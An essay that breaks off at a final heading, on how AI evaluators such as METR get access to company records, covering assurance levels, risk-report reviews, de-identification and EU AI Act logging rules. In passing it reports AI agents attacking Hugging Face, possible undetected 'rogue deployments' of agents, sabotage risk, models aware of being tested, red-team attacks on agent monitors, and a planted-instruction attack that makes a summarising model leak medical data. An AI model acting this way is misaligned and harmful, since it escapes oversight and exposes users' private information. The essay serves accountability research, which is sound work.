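An evaluator who queries the public model writes every prompt and so chooses every transcript. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, a 2024 talk, recommended this access as the minimum for an audit, partly because it lets auditors test situations that have not come up yet. The company still decides which model the public gets. Brundage and colleagues warn of what they call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models at once, including research models and versions for particular customers, and an audit of the best-behaved one can be accurate and still mislead readers about the company. Most of the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that the public could not query.

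In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which shows them only a model's inputs and outputs. They distinguished this from white-box access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to things like documentation, training data and internal test results. These categories describe the kind of material an auditor sees, so a company that grants outside-the-box access may still choose the individual documents.

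Companies can go beyond the public model by letting evaluators test an internal one and read its raw chain of thought. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did this in early 2026 for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each provided the most capable model it had at the time. METR ran its own tests, so it chose its own sample of behaviour, but it relied on the companies to tell it which model was the most capable. Readers may see much less of the reasoning than the evaluator did. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning among the redactions, and wrote that none affected METR's conclusions.

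The company and the outside evaluator share the choice of documents and interviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) checked Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, sample data from earlier alignment assessments (tests of whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended), and the evidence behind a past decision about Opus 4's autonomy. METR then asked for more information on five points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

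METR also had Anthropic fill in an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. This puts the company on record, so a false answer would be a misstatement, not just the omission of an awkward document. But METR could not publish the answers, so outsiders can't check them against later evidence.

The sample data from the alignment assessments was unredacted. This means that nothing was removed from the transcripts the company handed over, but it doesn't help evaluators learn what was in the transcripts the company held back.

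With the deepest access, evaluators search the company's systems themselves. METR could not do this at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", intended to help evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese article *Anthropic gives six people at evaluator METR employee-like internal access* (2026) reported that the six evaluators could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that they also got company hardware and desks.

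People with this sort of access can draw their own samples and check whether a search the company ran was sensible. They may also overlook the same things the company does. Anthropic's own employees already had this access when they missed the batch of transcripts in July 2026.

Outsiders can avoid the problem of selected records by producing their own evidence. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's internal monitoring of its AI agents, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. A working attack on a monitor is good evidence of a weakness no matter who chose the monitor. If the attackers had found nothing at Anthropic, though, the result would not have ruled out weaknesses elsewhere, because the exercise covered only a subset of the company's systems.

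### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues also proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit can give, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4.

| Level and length | Evidence the auditor gets | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, a little internal information, written statements from the company | That the company's statements are largely true |
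| AAL-2, months or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and decisions, past incidents, interviews across the company | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of where they came from, authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
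| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure, several independently selected audit teams, unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit.

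AAL-2 matters most for log samples because it is the first level at which auditors receive any. The auditor has to assume that the samples are representative, and that assumption is much safer if the auditor drew them at random than if the company picked them. The scale requires "samples of training and testing logs", and either method would meet that requirement.

An AAL-2 audit is supposed to catch companies that present only their favourable test results. The auditor reruns some of the company's tests to check that it carried them out as described. This can work for tests, but it is much less useful for records of what a model did for customers or employees last month, because nobody can rerun those events.

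The proposal includes random sampling of logs only at the highest levels of assurance, as one of the safeguards against selective disclosure. It seems odd to reserve it for those levels. The proof of origin that AAL-3 requires needs new technology, but a company that can list its transcripts can already let an auditor choose from the list at random.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

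Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed several of them. The reviews give some idea of what an outsider can find with access to more than the public version.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR noted some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and took it as a sign that there might be more. METR also worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results.

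The review METR published in May was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models automating research and development, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response to a question as a negative one.

One blank answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose 20 people get a yes-or-no question, 19 answer no and one leaves it blank. Counting the blank as a no gives 0 yes answers out of 20, but the correct result is either 0 or 1, by the same worst-case reasoning that applies to withheld runs. Someone who saw only the total could not detect the mistake. It may well have been innocent, but it happened to favour the company's conclusion.

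METR had larger objections to the survey, including its size, framing and coarse answer options, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion given only the evidence in the original report. It eventually agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. In the March review, too, METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Both times, evidence that Anthropic had not selected helped support a conclusion in Anthropic's favour. An evaluator would have much less of that evidence for a model that never leaves the company.

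Companies can also affect a review by fixing their reports while it is under way. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had dealt with some of the original issues, and METR had added some new ones. The changes improved Anthropic's report, but readers saw only METR's verdict on the revised text. For the March and May reviews, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and told readers to refer to the first. This is good practice because what a company first chose to present helps readers judge how far to trust its next report.

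Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had public and private versions that differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was only just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

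The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company felt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

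### Who could redact, and who could stop publication

The terms of METR's engagements have varied a good deal, even with the same company.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Who picked it | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, sample data, answers to questions | Mainly Anthropic, with follow-up questions from METR | Redacted its own report, and METR judged the redactions |
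| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Mainly Anthropic | Redacted its own report, and METR commented on the redactions |
| Review of the February report's research section, May 2026 | The report and some non-public material, part of it from earlier joint work | Mainly Anthropic | Left non-public evidence out of its own report |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models with raw chain of thought, other non-public information | METR chose its tests and the companies supplied the information | Could redact or anonymise non-public information, or drop out silently, but could not block the report |
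| Investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, agreed September 2026 | Promised access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the incidents' dates | Anthropic began assembling the transcripts | Not covered in Anthropic's summary of the agreement |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Anthropic | Could redact anything or veto publication, and did neither |
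| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic shared the data and METR analysed it | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the October 2026 review but did not use it. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. METR agreed to the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and expected different terms in future. Akinai's article reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement.

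The November assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

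METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

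The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company has been. Evaluators who spend eleven weeks with internal data will have plenty that the company wants to remove, while those who see only a single document written for outside reviewers may have nothing. If companies keep deepening access on these terms, evaluators will learn more, but the gap between what they know and what they can publish may well widen.

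Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, according to METR, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, argues that evaluators should avoid asking others to trust their judgment where possible. Outside scientists will generally have to believe that evaluators aren't lying, but they should be able to see enough of the evidence to form their own view. Cotra adds that this would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. The November assessment falls well short of giving outsiders that much evidence, though the redactions were Anthropic's choice.

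Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to request the missing material. In a reply a week later, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

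### Leaving without anyone knowing

METR had more editorial freedom in the four-company report from May 2026 than in its earlier work, because the companies had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits and additions in response. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

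However, any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment before deciding whether to stay.

If five companies take part and the one with the worst findings leaves, METR could publish a report on the other four in which every statement is true but the average looks better than it would with all five. Even if the records from the four are excellent, the companies are a selected sample. The unravelling argument requires readers to hold the fifth company's silence against it, which they can't do if they don't know it took part.

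METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator depends more on the relationship than the company does on the evaluation.

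The exit option had some merit in a first attempt. Without it, METR might have had fewer companies, or none, and those that stayed out could have done so just as quietly. The option would be harder to justify in a repeat, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, because by then results for the four companies will be public and people will notice if one is missing.

### The investigation of Anthropic's incidents

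The agreement on Anthropic's four incidents is more generous than the terms METR had at OpenAI, where it spent six days on site. Anthropic said the agreement gives METR wide-ranging access for eight weeks, with the option to extend, and that it intended to allow as much time as METR considered necessary. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The investigators can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could be important given what OpenAI's fixed dates left out.

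METR does not appear to have reported on the four incidents yet. In early December 2026, its home page featured its Hugging Face investigation and its assessment of research speed at Anthropic, but nothing on the incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, they ended in November, although the two sides may have extended them. Until METR publishes, almost all public information about the incidents, including the count of four, comes from Anthropic.

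### What evaluators' own rules cover

METR's current approach to transparency, set out in October 2026, deals mainly with the end of the process. In the November assessment, this approach gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on redacted material. METR had already judged redactions in its October 2025 review by their scope, the company's reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found them reasonable on all counts, and persuaded Anthropic to add a summary of some of the removed evidence about how its models differed.

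This kind of statement is useful, but it covers only what the evaluators saw and could not publish. Evaluators can't report that records were missing if they never knew the records existed. A report could truthfully state that the company had redacted nothing, even if the company had picked every transcript the evaluators read.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that a company can also leave evidence out of a report without marking a redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

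Brundage and colleagues want more than disclosure. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. They say established standards for financial audits provide for this. They also propose a fair process for settling disputes about whether a refusal was justified. The economic argument for full disclosure depends on a penalty for silence, which most AI evaluations lack and this rule would supply. But auditors can apply the rule only to records they know to ask for, and a company can nearly always offer some justification.

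## Why do companies want to choose, and can their reasons be met another way?

Companies usually justify choosing the records themselves by citing relevance, privacy, trade secrets, dangerous material or staff time. These are real concerns, but most can be addressed without letting the company choose.

### Knowing where to look

A developer's staff know which records are likely to matter, and a random draw can easily miss all of them. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over copyright, and requested a huge set of ChatGPT conversations as evidence. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the requested chats had nothing to do with the case. If so, a random sample of 300 chats would contain nothing relevant 97% of the time. OpenAI offered a targeted set of relevant logs instead. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*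 describes this option as far better for privacy.

That is a good argument for searching, but it leaves open who should design the search. Developers' searches can be poor, as OpenAI's first set of Hugging Face transcripts showed. A developer may also be able to find more than it admits. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. The accusation is unproven, but it is a reason for auditors to ask early what search tools exist.

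The developer's staff can still contribute useful knowledge by suggesting search terms and nominating records, as long as the auditor keeps the nominated records separate from any sample used to estimate a rate.

### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. The Decoder reported OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, told users that the demand for 20 million chats "risks your privacy without actually helping resolve the lawsuit". Those users are not parties to the case and have no chance to object. The judge still found the safeguards adequate.

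Critics doubt that companies care about privacy as much as they claim. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. Companies also let outsiders read chats when doing so benefits them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that the chats are anonymised, but that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible.

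Every extra reader does add some privacy risk, but users lose just as much privacy when the developer picks their chat as when it is drawn at random. They may lose more when the developer picks, because a random sample is mostly ordinary requests, while a set chosen for its relevance to some harm could consist largely of chats from people in crisis.

### Trade secrets and dangerous material

A rival could train its own model on leaked chain of thought and copy some of the original model's abilities. Transcripts can also reveal how a developer trains its models. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden scheming, regards bulk access to raw reasoning as a diffuse risk to intellectual property. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo wants evaluators to read the reasoning on machines the developer controls, with tight limits on how much data can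 leave. A few hundred transcripts would probably be too few to train a competing model, though a single one could still reveal a training method.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems.

Logs can also contain dangerous material, such as stolen passwords or a working exploit in the record of a cyberattack. The owner can cancel a password before anyone else reads the log, but an exploit stays dangerous until someone fixes the software. Anthropic excluded ways around its safeguards from its 2026 pilot, which was reasonable for studies of everyday use. But an auditor studying how users defeat the safeguards would need the excluded material, and a cleared specialist to read it.

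### Staff time

OpenAI said it would need about 12 weeks to anonymise 20 million chats. During METR's investigation, OpenAI said it did not have enough time and computing power to reconstruct when each agent took its actions. Its staff were still investigating the attack themselves.

This is a good reason to ask for less data or to wait longer for it, but not to let the developer choose the sample, because choosing also takes time. OpenAI's first set for METR took a more elaborate search than the much fuller set that followed. At a rate of 20 million chats in 12 weeks, anonymising a random 3,000 would take less than twenty minutes, plus setup time.

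### Removing what identifies people

The usual way to de-identify text is to use software to mask names, email addresses and similar details, but the rest of the text is often enough to identify someone. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 in which scientists discussed particular projects and used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of the interviews to published work. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 and verified 43 matches (3.4%).

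Wen and Li also made 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, so they could check every guess. They masked the names in a sample of interviews that AI models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. These people had posted about themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages, so they were easier to find than most. But for the six strongest setups, 89% to 97% of the guesses the model marked as high-confidence were right, so an attacker would know which ones to trust.

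Rewriting the text works better than masking. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a web-searching model could identify. After standard masking, three attacking models could still identify 26 to 40 of them. The researchers then had an AI model find and mask any detail that could be used in a web search, draft several replacements, and keep the version that revealed the least. After this, the attacking models could identify only zero to seven interviews, and the text kept about 72% to 76% of the information that a researcher might want.

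An auditor may need some of the missing quarter. If the software changes "I'm 15" to "I'm young", nobody can tell that the chatbot was advising a child. The developer also usually runs the software. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in July 2026 that the plaintiffs in the copyright case allege OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis. An auditor could guard against this by comparing a few rewritten chats with the originals at the developer's offices.

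### Reading on the company's premises

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Auditors read the original records on the company's machines, and the company checks what they take away. This protects trade secrets well but protects users less, because a stranger still reads their chats, even though no copy leaves the building.

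Even when auditors work on site, the company controls the list of records, the time allowed and what they may take out. OpenAI picked METR's first transcripts even though METR worked on site.

A secure research environment offers something similar at a distance. The auditor logs in to a workspace where they can analyse records but can't download them, and someone checks the results before release. A stricter version uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. As MINT Research describes it, the design has four steps:

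1. Google and AVERI each submit code, and both must approve it before anything runs.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement of which code it is running.
3. Google sends in the encrypted model, and AVERI sends in encrypted test questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, and only AVERI can decrypt and grade the answers.

The design AVERI used to test a model could also work for logs. The developer would submit its chats, the auditor would submit a classifier, and only the totals would come out. The auditor could then get its results without seeing the chats or revealing to the developer exactly what it was looking for.

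The pilot still relied partly on Google. AVERI accepted that some of the code was closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the hardware's statement. With logs, the developer would also decide which files to send in, which would be a further weakness.

### Running the auditor's questions on the company's computers

Anthropic built its tool Clio for its own research on how people use Claude. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why companies rarely share data on how people use their models, including privacy, competition, the distress that some chats cause reviewers and the number of chats. Clio has an AI model summarise each chat without private details, then groups similar summaries and discards small groups. A model describes each remaining group, and another check removes any description that still contains private information.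 In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio sorted them into the right categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 chats cost $48.81.

Anthropic soon used Clio more widely. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) describes an early study that began with about a million conversations from one week. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent. The same tool, renamed Anthropic Insights, was used to answer the outside groups' questions in the 2026 pilot.

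Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put chats in misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks to address this. The outside groups instead tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic withheld all results from one of Oxford's questions because it suspected a wording error.

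Anthropic also warns against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. A model required to find a fault in every chat will report one every time. For measuring rates, the company recommends classifiers with fixed categories. Any question that requires an answer for every chat should include "nothing notable" as an option.

In this arrangement, the developer still compiles the list, draws the sample, runs the model and reviews the results before release.

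Summaries can leak private information too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Suppose the tool discards groups of fewer than 50 chats. The attacker plants 49 chats that resemble the target's, with hidden instructions telling the AI model to reveal private details. If the tool groups the target's chat with them, the group reaches 50 and the tool can publish a description of it. In tests on synthetic medical chats, an attacker who knew only the target's age, gender and one symptom could extract the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases.

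Anthropic considers planted chats a possible but impractical threat, partly because it reveals a study's dates only afterwards. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this did not rule out their attack, because the researchers or people they know might plant chats during a study.

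Random sampling makes the attack much harder. If a study draws one chat in 400, an attacker would have to plant nearly 20,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being in it. The danger is greater when a study takes every chat on a narrow subject.

### Giving the records to a third party

The developer could also send its records to a neutral body, which would draw the sample, remove identifying details and pass the result to the auditor. The developer couldn't steer the draw, and the auditor would see only the chats it needed. But the neutral body would hold a huge collection of private chats that thieves might want to steal, and it still might not receive all the records. Giving the body only a list of record numbers would be safer. The body would draw from the list, and the developer would then produce the selected records.

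The body would also need to be independent of the developer. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested that companies might pay for audits without selecting the auditors, and the same rule could apply to this body.

### An example

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot encourages users' delusions. The company has 10 million private chats from the past month, and the true rate is 0.1%.

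The company could choose 3,000 chats, de-identify them and hand them over. If none of them contains a problem, the auditor learns only that 3,000 such chats exist.

If the auditor draws the 3,000 at random instead, the likely range is 0.02% to 0.29%, as in the earlier example of 3,000 random runs. The risk to users is about the same either way. If the chats are as revealing as Anthropic's interviews, someone with a leaked copy could identify about 100 people.

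Or the auditor could write a classifier and have the company run it on a random 250,000 chats. Suppose 250 of those chats are bad, and the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will flag about 2,700 chats, of which 200 are bad. The auditor can then read a random 300 of the flagged chats at the company's offices, find about 22 bad ones and estimate the 200 from those. To estimate how many bad chats the classifier misses, the auditor also plants 60 invented examples before the run. If the classifier catches 48 of them, the auditor would estimate that 0.1% of all the chats are bad, with a range of roughly 0.06% to 0.14%.

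| | Chosen by the company | Random, de-identified | Auditor's classifier, run inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' chats the auditor reads | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300, on site |
| Likely range for the rate | Almost anything | 0.02% to 0.29% | 0.06% to 0.14% |
| People identifiable if a copy leaks | About 100 | About 100 | None, as no chats leave |
| What the company controls | Everything | The list and the de-identification | The list and the running of the classifier |

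The third method gives the narrowest range and exposes the fewest chats, but it depends on invented examples. If real cases are subtler and the classifier catches only 40% of them, the true rate is twice the estimate.

### How evaluators protect what they receive

Companies also worry that evaluators will be hacked. METR (2026) set out in August how it sorts the data it gets from companies:

| Sensitivity | Examples |
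|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models, or with hidden chain of thought |
| Highly sensitive | Training methods, release dates, internal incidents |

METR restricts internal access to the last two categories. Under the confidentiality rules it described in February (METR, 2026), only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see that model's outputs, and staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Neither account has a separate category for users' private chats, and an evaluator that received them would need one.

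Two security incidents in 2026 tested these barriers. In March, attackers broke into a researcher's server and stole a key to public models, then used about $600,000 of credit in three weeks before METR noticed. The researcher had no access to the two most sensitive categories, so neither did the attackers. In May, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database that was meant to hold only less sensitive data but accidentally included some sensitive model outputs. An outside security researcher reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the system, but METR found no sign that they had reached the data.

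Developers can fairly cite this record as a reason to require auditors to read the most sensitive transcripts on site. But letting the developer pick the transcripts would not reduce the damage if someone stole them from an evaluator.

### When a developer may hold records back

Some records shouldn't go to an auditor, such as a company's legal advice or chats protected by a contract with a business customer, so the developer needs some power to exclude records. If it removes them before the sample is drawn, the auditor may never know. If the auditor first draws 3,000 record numbers and the developer then withholds 30, giving a reason for each, the auditor knows that 1% of the sample is missing. Even if all 30 were bad, the sample's fault rate would rise by only one percentage point, which could be acceptable in a study of common faults. But if a fault occurs in only one in 1,000 records,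 the auditor would expect to find three cases in the sample, and the 30 withheld records could contain ten times as many. Someone independent of the developer would then have to read them.

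## What do AI laws and codes say about who selects the records?

A developer can agree to let an auditor choose the sample, but it can also refuse unless a law gives someone else the choice. Such a law has to specify what a company must log, how long it must keep the logs, who may demand them and who picks which ones are read. Most current rules cover at least some of the first three but don't specify who picks the logs.

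The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act has one set of duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or recognise faces, and another for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can comply. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, mainly covers online platforms. In the United States, California's SB 53 covers the most advanced models and New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software.

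| Rule | What the company must record | Minimum time | Who can demand it | Who picks the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Events that help reveal risks | Six months | Regulators | Not stated |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, but no set logs | None for logs | The European Commission | The Commission specifies the information and the company compiles it |
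| Code of Practice | Tests and serious incidents | Ten years for descriptions of tests, five for incidents | The EU's AI Office | The company, at random |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Nothing extra | None | Approved researchers | Researchers specify the data and the platform extracts it |
| SB 53 | Published safety documents | Five years for redacted passages | The state gets summaries and incident reports | The company |
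| Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit | Six months after last use, for the published summary | Anyone can read the summary | The employer or vendor supplies the data |

### Logs of high-risk systems

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the provider (the company that supplies the system) decides which events to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual choices, such as inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, miss many failures in how people and AI work together. For example, a log might show that a person approved a decision, but not whether they understood that they were responsible for checking it.

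The article sets a minimum list of contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the people who verified the result, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". If a provider kept only this minimum, an auditor could study false matches but not failures to recognise someone, because the log would contain no images from those failures.

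Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Data protection law can override both. Six months is short for an investigation. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, and a company that deleted its logs after six months could have had none left from the incident.

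Regulators can ask for the logs under Article 21 if they give reasons and the provider controls the logs. Article 74 also gives them full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. Neither article mentions sampling, but "the automatically generated logs", read literally, means all of them, so a regulator could draw its own sample. Neither article gives independent auditors or researchers the same right.

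None of the logging duties in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly might therefore never have to keep logs. If its maker intends it for public authorities, however, the deadline is August 2030.

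### What the Commission can demand from model developers

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so it sets no minimum for logs of a general-purpose model's internal tests, such as those in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission has strong powers to request whatever records exist, and it has been able to use them since August 2, 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must specify what the Commission wants, and the developer risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The Commission could use this power to choose a sample by asking for a numbered list of every run in a set of tests, then drawing 3,000 numbers and requesting those transcripts. But it isn't required to do so, and a vaguer request for "relevant transcripts" would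 let the developer choose.

A company can be fined for leaving records out of its answer, but it is only clear that an answer is incomplete when the request is precise. If the request is for 3,000 numbered transcripts, sending 2,990 plainly falls short. But if it is for "relevant" transcripts, the company can send 80 and argue that those were the relevant ones.

Article 92 allows the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, to evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the Commission does, so the developer can't see which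 behaviours the Commission is testing and prepare for those tests.

The regulation has no rule on sampling existing logs. If the Commission ran its own tests, the developer would have no part in choosing the transcripts. But those transcripts would show only what the model does now, and an investigator often needs to know what it did in the past.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, a category that seems to include ChatGPT. The Office's officials can inspect a company remotely or on site, copy and seal records, and question staff. They can also order the company to keep all the data the Office needs, which would override ordinary deletion if the order came in time. They can enter premises only in the EU, so remote inspection could matter more for a developer that stores its logs in the United States.

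The rules on fines for incomplete answers are slightly unclear. When the AI Office makes a simple request, which the company may decline, it must warn about fines for incorrect or misleading answers. When it issues a binding decision, it must also warn about fines for incomplete answers. But another provision allows fines for an incomplete reply to "a request", without distinguishing between the two. If the AI Office is worried about selective disclosure, it would be safer issuing a decision.

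### Five random samples

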